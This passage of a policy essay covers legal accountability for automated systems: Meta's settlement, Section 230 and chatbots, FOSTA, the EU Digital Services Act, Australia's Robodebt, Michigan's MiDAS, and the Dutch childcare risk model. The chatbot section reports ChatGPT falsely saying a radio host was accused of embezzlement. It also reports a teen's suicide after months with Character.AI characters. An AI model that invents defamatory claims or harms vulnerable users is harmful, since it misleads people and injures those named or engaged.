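The changes to the apps may cost Meta more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them:

- Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.
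- Meta must stop showing them the number of likes on a post and must offer them a feed that is not personalised.
- It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.
- An independent auditor will check compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The states might not have won all of this at trial. Meta has now agreed to time limits and night-time blocks, but in 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also presided in Oakland, ruled in the individual injury cases that Section 230 barred claims over the lack of these features, because a company could provide them only by publishing less of its users' material.

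### When the service writes the words

A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its own answers, so it is hard to argue that another person provided them. At the hearing in *Gonzalez*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a program that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and would not be protected. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said they do not think it covers generative AI.

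The opposing argument is that a chatbot learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt, so it is a neutral tool like the blank box on Roommates.com. This argument is more convincing for some answers than others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local builder. If it quotes a customer's review word for word, it acts much like a search engine. If it summarizes three reviews and slightly misstates them, the error is the chatbot's own, although the raw material came from customers. If it invents a conviction for theft, no other person provided that information, and the builder has nobody else to sue.

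In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the app's characters. In its motion to dismiss, the company argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, and it did not rely on Section 230. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's words were speech. She allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims continue against Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders.

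In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in that case.

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 may still lose. ChatGPT gave a journalist a false answer stating that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for libel in Georgia, and OpenAI won in May 2025 without needing Section 230. The court found that the journalist had not believed the answer and that Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had lost anything. Liability for libel depends on what a speaker knew or should have known, and it is not obvious how to apply that test to a company whose program made up a sentence at someone else's request.

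### What happened when Congress narrowed the law

Congress has substantially narrowed Section 230 once. For years, traffickers had advertised children for sex on the website Backpage. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked a suit by three of the victims, even though they alleged that Backpage had designed its site to help traffickers. Two years later Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA) by 388 votes to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate.

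FOSTA withdrew Section 230's protection against certain civil claims by trafficking victims and against state prosecutions for trafficking. It also made it a federal crime to run a website with intent to promote prostitution. This offense reached well beyond trafficking, to sites where adults advertised their own services. Craigslist closed its personals section, including dating ads, within days of the Senate vote.

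The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought only one case under the new criminal provision in almost three years. No victim had won damages under it. Officials said that older laws had worked well enough. The Backpage case supports this, since the government had seized the site under those laws five days before President Trump signed FOSTA. The report also found that the trade had scattered to other websites, many hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

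Victims who sued under the exception also had a hard case to prove. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that they must show that the website itself knowingly took part in trafficking, so a site that ignored complaints would usually not be liable.

The evidence of harm is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Hacking//Hustling, a group run by sex workers, surveyed 98 sex workers online. About 72% reported less stable incomes after the change, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The group opposed the law, and the respondents were volunteers. Nobody can separate the effects of FOSTA from those of the Backpage seizure, because both happened in the same week. Still, it is difficult to find a benefit that would outweigh even modest harms of this kind. Congress had threatened websites with heavy liability for an offence they could not easily distinguish from lawful conduct, and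 some responded by closing whole sections.

Three later bills, none of which has become law, went further. A 2023 bill would have excluded generative AI from Section 230. A bill from Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly would make platforms liable for some injuries that their recommendation algorithms cause. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin proposed repealing Section 230 two years after their bill became law, to force the companies to negotiate a replacement.

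Congress spent more of 2026 on children's safety. The House passed a package of bills in June, and a Senate committee later approved four rival proposals covering addictive design and AI chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators called the House package "toothless". The main dispute is over a "duty of care", a general legal duty to protect young users, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to speed the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act to a vote, as Charles (2026) reported in *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*.

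### Europe's alternative

Europeans argue less than Americans about whether a host loses its safe harbour by recommending a post. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that YouTube did not lose its safe harbour merely because it recommended videos automatically, and the EU kept the safe harbour in its Digital Services Act of 2022. The European protection covers only information that a user provides, so it may not cover a chatbot's own answers either.

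The Act's larger change is to impose duties that apply whether or not any particular post is illegal. A service with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess each year what "systemic risks" its design creates. These include the spread of illegal material and harm to elections, public health and children. The service must reduce the risks it finds and pay for an independent audit every year. It must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. The maximum fine for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion, roughly the minimum it has agreed to pay the American states over a decade.

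The Act also requires a new assessment before a large service launches a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on these risks. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, in France and Spain without doing one. An American plaintiff would normally have had to wait until somebody was hurt, but the Commission opened a case over the missing assessment and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them within days, and in August it made a binding promise not to bring them back anywhere in the EU.

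Other cases have moved more slowly. The Commission began investigating X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine under the Act two years later. It fined X €120 million for selling "verified" badges without checking who the buyers were, keeping an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructing researchers who wanted its data. None of these breaches concerned the yearly risk assessments, which companies write themselves. Companies also choose their own auditors.

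In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over addictive design. It objected to endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations, and said TikTok had not properly assessed how these could harm children. Many of these features are also at issue in the American lawsuits, but the Commission does not have to prove that they injured any particular child.

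## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

The Australian government both ran Robodebt's automated system and wrote the rules for it, whereas in trading and on the internet, governments wrote rules for systems that private companies ran. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used tax records and a simple formula to demand money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, although the formula could not show what any of them owed.

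The former judge Catherine Holmes later led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel witnesses and documents. Its *Report* (2023) is the fullest account of what happened inside the government.

### Why the fortnight matters

Australian benefits shrink as a recipient earns more, and the Social Security Act 1991 generally tests earnings each fortnight. Someone who loses a job in January can get help that month, even after a year of high earnings. The Act also restricts when the government can claim money back. *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (Brumby-Rendell, 2019), from a later test case, points out that a payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a provision of the Act makes it one, and that the main provision applies when the person was not entitled to the payment. To establish that, an official has to know what the person earned in the fortnights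 they received benefits.

The Australian Taxation Office holds a different figure, the total an employer reports paying a worker over a period, which can be the whole financial year. Income averaging spreads that total evenly over the period and treats the result as the worker's income in each fortnight.

A simplified example shows what goes wrong, using round numbers instead of real benefit rates. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 on a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit and reports this truthfully, so she correctly receives the full $500.

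| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None | $50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | $450 |

Her tax record shows $26,000 for the year, or $1,000 a fortnight. With that income, her benefit would have fallen by half of $900, leaving $50. The formula therefore gives an overpayment of $450 in each of 13 fortnights, for a false debt of $5,850. Robodebt usually added a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to $6,435.

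Suppose a second woman did cheat. She also earned $26,000, but she earned it during the 13 fortnights when she claimed the benefit, and she hid it. She was entitled to nothing and owes the full $6,500. Averaging gives her the same $5,850 debt as the first woman. Their annual incomes are identical, so any calculation based only on that figure will give them the same debt.

Averaging works for people with steady pay. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, staff had used it fairly rarely before Robodebt, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence, and the Commission accepted that this could be lawful. The Act also allows averaging in a few defined situations, but an early planning document for Robodebt misread one of these provisions as a general permission.

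But people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Before the scheme started, a 2014 analysis by the department that ran it found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had calculated by hand. That figure includes small differences, so it doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing, but it should have ruled out averaging as proof of a debt.

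### The officer who used to check

The Department of Human Services, which ran the payments agency Centrelink, had compared its records with the Tax Office's for years. A mismatch was only a reason to look more closely. Each year, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might claim a debt only after this review. This description comes from the Commission's overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

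Under Robodebt, a computer found the mismatch, and the department wrote to the recipient demanding that they explain it online. If the recipient did not reply, or the department did not accept the explanation, the system averaged the tax figure and raised a debt. In September 2016, after a limited release involving about 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files the old system had reviewed in a year. The government's first target was 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken compliance officers 43 years to review at their old pace.

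Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money owed. But the planners assumed that so many mismatches meant a large amount was still owed.

The scheme could save money only if staff did little of the work. The department left its compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It asked for earnings details from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep their payslips for six months. Some employers who could have supplied the records had since gone out of business, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on welfare.

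Recipients now had to prove that they owed nothing, although the Act required the government to establish that a debt existed. Officials in Michigan and the Netherlands put people accused of benefit fraud in a similar position. In Australia, the department could bill people for a suspected debt simply because they had not replied to it. It knew that many would not reply, as about 60% of recipients had not done so in its 2015 pilots. Many of the people it wrote to had left the benefit system years earlier and had moved house.

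Replying could be risky too. The first letter asked people to confirm their employer's name and their total pay for a stated period, often a full year. It did not warn them that if they did, the system would average the total across the whole period, even if they had worked for only part of it. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged pay against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. The debt notices did not explain how the department had calculated the amount.

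### The legal advice Cabinet never saw

Human Services ran the payments, but the separate Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare law and policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. A policy adviser there added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

In February 2015, Human Services sent a proposal for the scheme to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services. It noted that Social Services thought new legislation would be needed. Morrison signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to the law. Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal stated that no legislation was needed.

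The plan was the same, but officials had removed any reference to averaging and added an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income. Asking Parliament to authorise averaging would have meant changing the basis of people's benefits years after they had received them. Such a bill would have met strong opposition, and the government was counting on the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

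The Commission found that one senior Human Services official deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet, and that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice about legislation had changed. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

### How the Ombudsman came to clear the scheme

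By January 2017, newspapers and television were running many stories about false debts. Some people had first learned of their supposed debts when a debt collector rang. In December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare groups, had written to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, to explain that averaging produced wrong figures. The Commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point. Ministers defended it instead, and Tudge's office used the media against recipients who complained.

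The acting head of Human Services asked his staff whether averaging was legal. The department had never obtained legal advice on this use of averaging. The Commission found that Campbell then had staff stop preparing the advice because she feared the Commonwealth Ombudsman might discover that the scheme was unlawful. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had just opened an inquiry into Robodebt.

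Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who thought averaging was acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or court ruling. The department held back the 2014 advice until the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice. Officials then said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let recipients correct the tax figures. This was untrue, because the plan had always included that step. It was also irrelevant, because a chance to correct a figure does not turn the figure into evidence about any particular fortnight.

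The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised the online system's many technical faults but concluded that its rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The Commission called the two departments' conduct deception, but the Ombudsman had seen the 2014 advice before publishing and chose not to raise the legal question. Human Services had also contributed heavily to the report's wording. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report whenever anyone questioned whether the scheme was legal.

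### Tribunal rulings nobody else could read

Anyone who received a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could re-examine the facts and replace the department's decision. At the first level, the tribunal heard cases in private, usually with only the recipient present, and did not publish its rulings. Each ruling settled one person's case, and neither the department nor other tribunal members had to follow it in later cases.

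In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment and therefore could not create a debt. He had ordered the department to answer several legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions avoided saying whether averaging was lawful.

According to *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), the tribunal made 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances. Almost four in five therefore went against the department, which appealed none of them. Its lawyers had reviewed the rulings and found no errors of law.

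An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second level, where decisions usually became public. In May 2018 one internal recommendation was against appealing, because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The department followed the tribunal's orders for each successful recipient but kept averaging everyone else's income. It justified this by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted the method. The head of Social Services had a legal duty to take relevant rulings into account, but nobody passed them on.

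Carney set out his criticisms in an article, and another tribunal member relied on it in a 2018 ruling. This time Social Services asked an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, for its opinion. In a draft delivered that August, the firm advised that the Act did not permit averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, so the scheme continued for another 15 months.

The Administrative Review Council, an official body that monitored federal administrative law, might have noticed the pattern in the rulings and reported it to the attorney-general. But the council lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

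### Deanna Amato and the end of averaging

Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the government's lawyers advised in March that averaging could not prove she owed anything. Human Services could have asked the court for a ruling, but instead it recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. At its lawyers' suggestion, it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers.

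The second case concerned Deanna Amato, who had received Austudy, a student benefit, for five fortnights in 2012. In March 2018, the department averaged her year's pay from a café and demanded $3,215.38, including a penalty of $291.10. Even without the penalty, this was $42 more than all the Austudy she had received in the period, because the department had charged her for a fortnight in which it had paid her nothing. It sent its letters to an old address, and Amato had no duty to report her move because she was no longer receiving benefits. She found out about the debt in January 2019, several months after the department took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87.

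Amato contacted the department, and an officer checked her file. The officer removed the extra fortnight, left the averaging in place and sent her a new bill for $2,754.82. The department used its legal powers to get pay details from her employer and bank only after she had gone to court. It then calculated that it had overpaid her by $1.48, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019).

In August the department told Amato that she owed nothing and returned her refund, but her case continued. The Solicitor-General advised in September that averaged income could not prove a debt unless there was other evidence that the person's pay had been steady. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone, and on 25 November it conceded that Amato's debt, the penalty and the seizure of her refund had been unlawful. Two days later, Justice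 Jennifer Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. Information Age reported that the orders described the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". The government also had to pay her $92 in interest.

Because the two sides had agreed on the orders, there was no contested hearing and no long judgment. But the government could hardly defend the same calculation in other people's cases. In May 2020, after more advice from the Solicitor-General, it promised to refund or cancel every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It returned $746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of almost $2,000 each, and cancelled debts totalling $1.751 billion, about as much as the whole package had been supposed to save.

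### Two class actions

Recipients had started a class action on the same day the government announced the end of averaging. The two sides settled in November 2020, on the morning set for the trial. Under the settlement, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021, the government paid $112 million, including legal costs, mostly as interest on the money it had wrongly held (Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). Shared equally among the people who received refunds, that would have been less than $300 each, but eligibility and amounts varied. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that most people in the class action received only nominal sums and that many others did not qualify.

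When the recipients' lawyers settled, they had not seen some of the most damaging documents, which came out at the Royal Commission and showed that senior officials had known about the legal problem. In September 2024 the lawyers appealed against the settlement to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, according to a timeline copied by North Coast Voices. Misfeasance is a deliberate abuse of official power and is much harder to prove than a mistake about the law. A year later, in *Knox v Commonwealth*, the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, more than four times the first settlement.

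### What the Royal Commission recommended

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. In her July 2023 report, Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Some people who had received debts under the scheme had taken their own lives. The departments sometimes reviewed an individual case after a death, but the deaths never led them to re-examine the whole scheme.

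Holmes also wrote a sealed chapter naming people she had referred for possible civil or criminal action. The chapter became public in March 2026. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, reported that it named Morrison and five public servants. A referral is a request for another body to investigate, not a finding of guilt.

Many of the 57 recommendations respond to specific failures in the scheme's history. Departments proposing a budget measure should state whether it needs new legislation and attach any legal advice on the point. If a department leaves legal advice in draft, it should record its reasons within three months. Officials should have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman, and the tribunal should publish important welfare rulings.

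Two recommendations concern automation. The first is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how the system works, and published rules that independent experts can examine. The second is that the government consider giving a public body the power to audit automated systems.

The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, some only in principle. Its count omits an unnumbered recommendation to repeal a section of freedom of information law that protects Cabinet documents. Accepting the two recommendations on automation also committed it to little, because a government can "consider" legislation for years without introducing any.

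It acted faster on the tribunal. In 2024 Parliament replaced the old body with an Administrative Review Tribunal, which must publish decisions that involve significant points of law. Its president must tell ministers about recurring problems in its cases, and the tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A new panel of senior members can rule on an important question, and other non-judicial members must take that ruling into account in similar cases. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council.

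Kyrou, the old tribunal's president, believes it would have dealt with Robodebt by March 2017, when Carney made his ruling, if it had had these powers. That is plausible, although he acknowledges that the department could have found a way to avoid a panel decision. An agency can still drop a debt whenever a case looks risky, as Human Services tried to do with Masterton's.

### Automated decisions in 2026

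In July 2026, three years after Holmes reported, the government announced that the attorney-general would lead work on regulating automated decisions by federal agencies (iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). The government's AI safety priorities also included the planned framework, according to Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care* (2026).

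On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to put the two automation recommendations into law. According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable. It would also generally prevent agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. Bills from independents rarely pass without government support.

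Chaney told parliament that an automated tool had been deciding how much support older Australians received at home, and that human assessors could not override it when they thought it was wrong. Wright (2026) reports in *No more Robodebt* that the tool had been in use for nearly a year. Chaney accepted that automation could handle routine decisions faster and more consistently than people, but argued that an agency should have safeguards before automating decisions.

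Jobseekers can also lose their payments under the targeted compliance framework if they do not meet its requirements. The employment department confirmed in October 2026 that suspended penalties would resume in the last week of the month, after changes to the computer system and better staff training. The government had begun suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years earlier because the computer system was full of errors and did not apply social security policy properly. Welfare advocates quoted in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) objected that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions.

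### Was the law ignored or missing?

There is a good case that Australia already had all the law it needed. The Act based benefits on income in each fortnight, officials had the power to ask employers for pay records, and government lawyers had warned that averaging did not fit the Act. BTW Media points out that the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 also already allowed computers to make decisions under the control of the department's head. Averaging was just as unlawful when done by hand, and officers did raise averaged debts that way in 2015, before the online system was ready. Officials who were willing to hide averaging from Cabinet might also have ignored a law on automation.

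Those who think the law was inadequate can reply that it let a computer make decisions without requiring anyone to test the program or publish its rules. It also gave officers the power to question employers but did not clearly require them to use it. The old checks were departmental practice, so the department could drop them without asking Parliament. This mattered more once the system was sending 20,000 notices a week. An appeal that corrected a mistake in one file could not stop the computer from repeating it in thousands of others.

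The first argument is right that the debts were unlawful, as the government eventually conceded, but it explains less about why the scheme lasted almost three years after the press exposed it. Making the department publish its formula would probably not have been enough, because critics had worked out what averaging did by January 2017. They lacked a quick way to get a ruling that the department would have to follow in every case. The new tribunal panel partly provides one, and it would be just as useful against an unlawful scheme run without computers.

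Requiring a person to review or approve each automated action before it takes effect, known as a human in the loop, would not have been enough either. In early 2017 Tudge had the department add a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. Amato's debt came a year later, and another officer reviewed her file in 2019. Neither the manual step nor the 2019 review included asking her employer what it had paid her each fortnight, the only check that would have shown the debt was wrong.

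## Automated fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the officials behind Robodebt by letting a computer decide that people had committed fraud. In the Netherlands, a computer only chose which benefit claims to check, and staff made every decision, but thousands of families still ended up with ruinous debts.

### How a mismatch became fraud

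The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went into service in October 2013. It compared what people said in their unemployment benefit claims with what their employers reported. Steve Gray, a lawyer who represented unemployed workers, told the radio network Michigan Public (2015) that if the two did not match, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human involvement.

Many mismatches were innocent. Northern Express (2025), a local newspaper, describes a part-time worker named Martin who had to report her pay to the state every week. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half, while the employer reported what she had actually earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $200 the next, she would have reported $150 for each week, the right total but two wrong weekly figures. MiDAS treated the difference as fraud.

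Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which pay records cannot show. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency relied on an online questionnaire to establish intent. In the lawsuit that led to the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), claimants alleged that the questionnaire did not explain what the agency suspected. The agency posted it only to the claimant's online account and sent no letter or email about it. Many people had stopped checking their accounts because they no longer received benefits. If a claimant did not answer, the system recorded fraud.

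The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Someone who had supposedly received $2,000 too much owed $10,000 in repayment and penalty before interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds. In 2014 the agency recorded over 26,000 fraud cases, more than five times its yearly average, which should have made officials suspicious of the system. Government Technology reported that agency records pointed to a fault in data transferred from the old mainframe, and that officials should have known about it more than a year before they stopped using MiDAS without human checks in August 2015.

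By then the system had flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first re-examined 22,427 of them and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). It upheld roughly 1,600. The 93% figure applies only to this first batch, which the computer had decided alone, although it is often quoted as the error rate of the whole system.

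A wider review in 2017 covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR (2017). The state had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people. A reversal means that the agency could no longer defend its finding of fraud, though the person may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake.

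Claimants had always had a formal right to appeal, but the state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

### Bauserman and the six-month limit

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 Michigan's unemployment agency told him that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed on time. The hearing office sent the case back to the agency, which took his tax refund on 16 June 2015 while the case was still unresolved. At the end of September the agency accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing. It later returned his money.

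Bauserman had sued three weeks before the agency cleared him. He wanted compensation for himself and others in the same position, arguing that the agency had taken their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond.

Michigan required anyone suing the state over property damage or personal injury to file the claim, or formal notice of it, within six months, and the courts applied that limit to this case. In 2017 the Court of Appeals ruled that Bauserman had filed too late. If the six months ran from the December notice, his right to sue over the seizure would have expired on 3 June 2015, 13 days before the agency took anything from him.

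The Michigan Supreme Court heard the dispute in 2018 and rejected that result the following year. It held that the harm is the loss of property, so the time limit runs from the day the state first takes some. Bauserman and a second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, were therefore in time, but a third, Karl Williams, was not. Broe's case shows the problem with starting the clock at the notice, because the agency had put his notices in an online account he no longer used and then initially rejected his appeal as late.

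The next dispute was whether the plaintiffs could get damages. Michigan's constitution guarantees due process but does not mention compensation, and the agency argued that claimants already had other remedies under unemployment law. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the agency, four to three. The majority held that people can claim damages when the state violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The benefit appeals process was not an adequate remedy, because the plaintiffs were complaining about how the agency had seized their property and did not need a new decision on their benefits.

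Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages. The majority answered that a right nobody can enforce is little more than a hope. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) points out that the US Supreme Court had moved closer to Viviano's view on the federal constitution a few weeks earlier. The same complaint against a federal agency would therefore almost certainly have failed.

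The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the agency had violated the constitution. The state settled for $20 million, and a court approved the deal in January 2024, more than eight years after Bauserman sued. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, which works out at under $7,000 each before legal costs. As many as 40,000 people may have been affected, so most of them received a refund at best. The six-month limit still excluded people like Williams, whose money the agency had taken too early.

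### The all-or-nothing rule

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The government pays it in advance, based on an estimate of the family's income and childcare hours, and settles the final amount after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years the benefits office, then part of the tax administration, held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any allowance for that year. The country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, accepted this reading of the law.

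Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year. The allowance covers €10,800, and the parents owe the remaining €1,200 but have proof of paying only €900 of that. Under the strict reading, they had to repay the whole €10,800 because of the €300 gap, even though the money had gone to the childcare provider. Poorer families received the largest allowances, so the largest repayment demands went to the families least able to pay them.

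The benefits office also labelled some parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", and could then refuse them an affordable payment plan. During some periods, staff applied the label automatically to any debt above a certain amount. The strict reading of the law created large debts from small errors, and the office then treated the size of those debts as a sign of bad faith.

The office also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers, including parents who had done nothing wrong. The National Ombudsman criticised this approach in 2017 as disproportionately harsh, and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, later cited that finding.

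### How the risk model scored applications

The office could not check every application by hand, so from April 2013 it used a risk model to choose which ones staff should examine. The government described the model in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

Staff trained the model on thousands of past applications that they had judged correct or incorrect. The model identified features that were more common among the incorrect ones and assigned each a weight. For example, errors might be more frequent when a family lived more than 10 kilometres from the childcare provider. A small parental contribution also tended to raise the score.

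Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff then examined as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

One feature was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, and those with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The office had included the feature partly because of a scandal over Bulgarians who claimed Dutch benefits fraudulently, and partly because staff thought foreign applicants made more mistakes. The feature gradually lost its predictive value. The office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the housing benefit version in April 2019.

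Removing it still left an indirect sign of where people came from, because the model also considered how long an applicant had held a Dutch citizen number. Recent immigrants have usually held theirs for less time than people born in the country. A later government analysis found that this feature also had a discriminatory effect. Single parents, people without Dutch nationality, and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the thousand highest childcare scores. This is partly because of who receives large allowances, but the government accepted that the model may also have been biased.

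The model was self-learning in that the office kept updating it with the results of new checks, including checks on applications the model had picked. The government admitted in its letter that when parents failed to send documents, or the office failed to record them properly, staff wrongly cut the allowance. Such a case could then go back into the model as an example of an incorrect application, which would raise the scores of similar families. The office also added some randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened this effect but not removed it, because staff judged them under the same rules.

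### How the model and the law compounded each other

The model affected a family's chance of being checked, and the law determined how much a mistake would cost them. Multiplying the two gives the average loss from a mistake, assuming staff find it whenever they check. The table uses invented odds of a check to compare this loss for the family with the €300 gap under the all-or-nothing rule and under a proportional rule that reclaims only the matching share of the allowance, €270.

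| Chance of a check | Proportional rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €2.70 | €108 |
| 1 in 10 | €27 | €1,080 |

If a family is ten times as likely to face a check and the rule is forty times as harsh, its expected loss is 400 times as large. A biased model would still have been unfair under the proportional rule, but few families would have lost their homes over €270.

The office had meant the model to protect parents by catching errors before large overpayments built up, but under the strict rule, a check could itself leave parents with a crippling debt.

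The model picked nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 for childcare allowance and 67,000 for housing benefit. Staff cut or stopped benefits in between 60% and 70% of these cases. They decided what counted as an error, and a missing document could be enough, so this rate does not show that the model was accurate.

About 12% of the childcare benefit applications that the model picked led to the "intent or gross negligence" label, compared with less than 1% of the housing benefit applications it picked. The office chose both groups in a similar way, so the law and the size of the debts probably explain much of the difference, though the comparison is rough.

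The benefits office later examined whether people picked by the model had received harsher treatment. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, compared 1,200 files picked by the model with 1,200 that staff had checked for other reasons. It found no sign that the first group fared worse. But the comparison files also came from people the office considered high-risk, and the housing group turned out to be unsuitable. The study shows that staff were about as strict with one group of suspects as with another, but provides little evidence of how becoming a suspect affected people.

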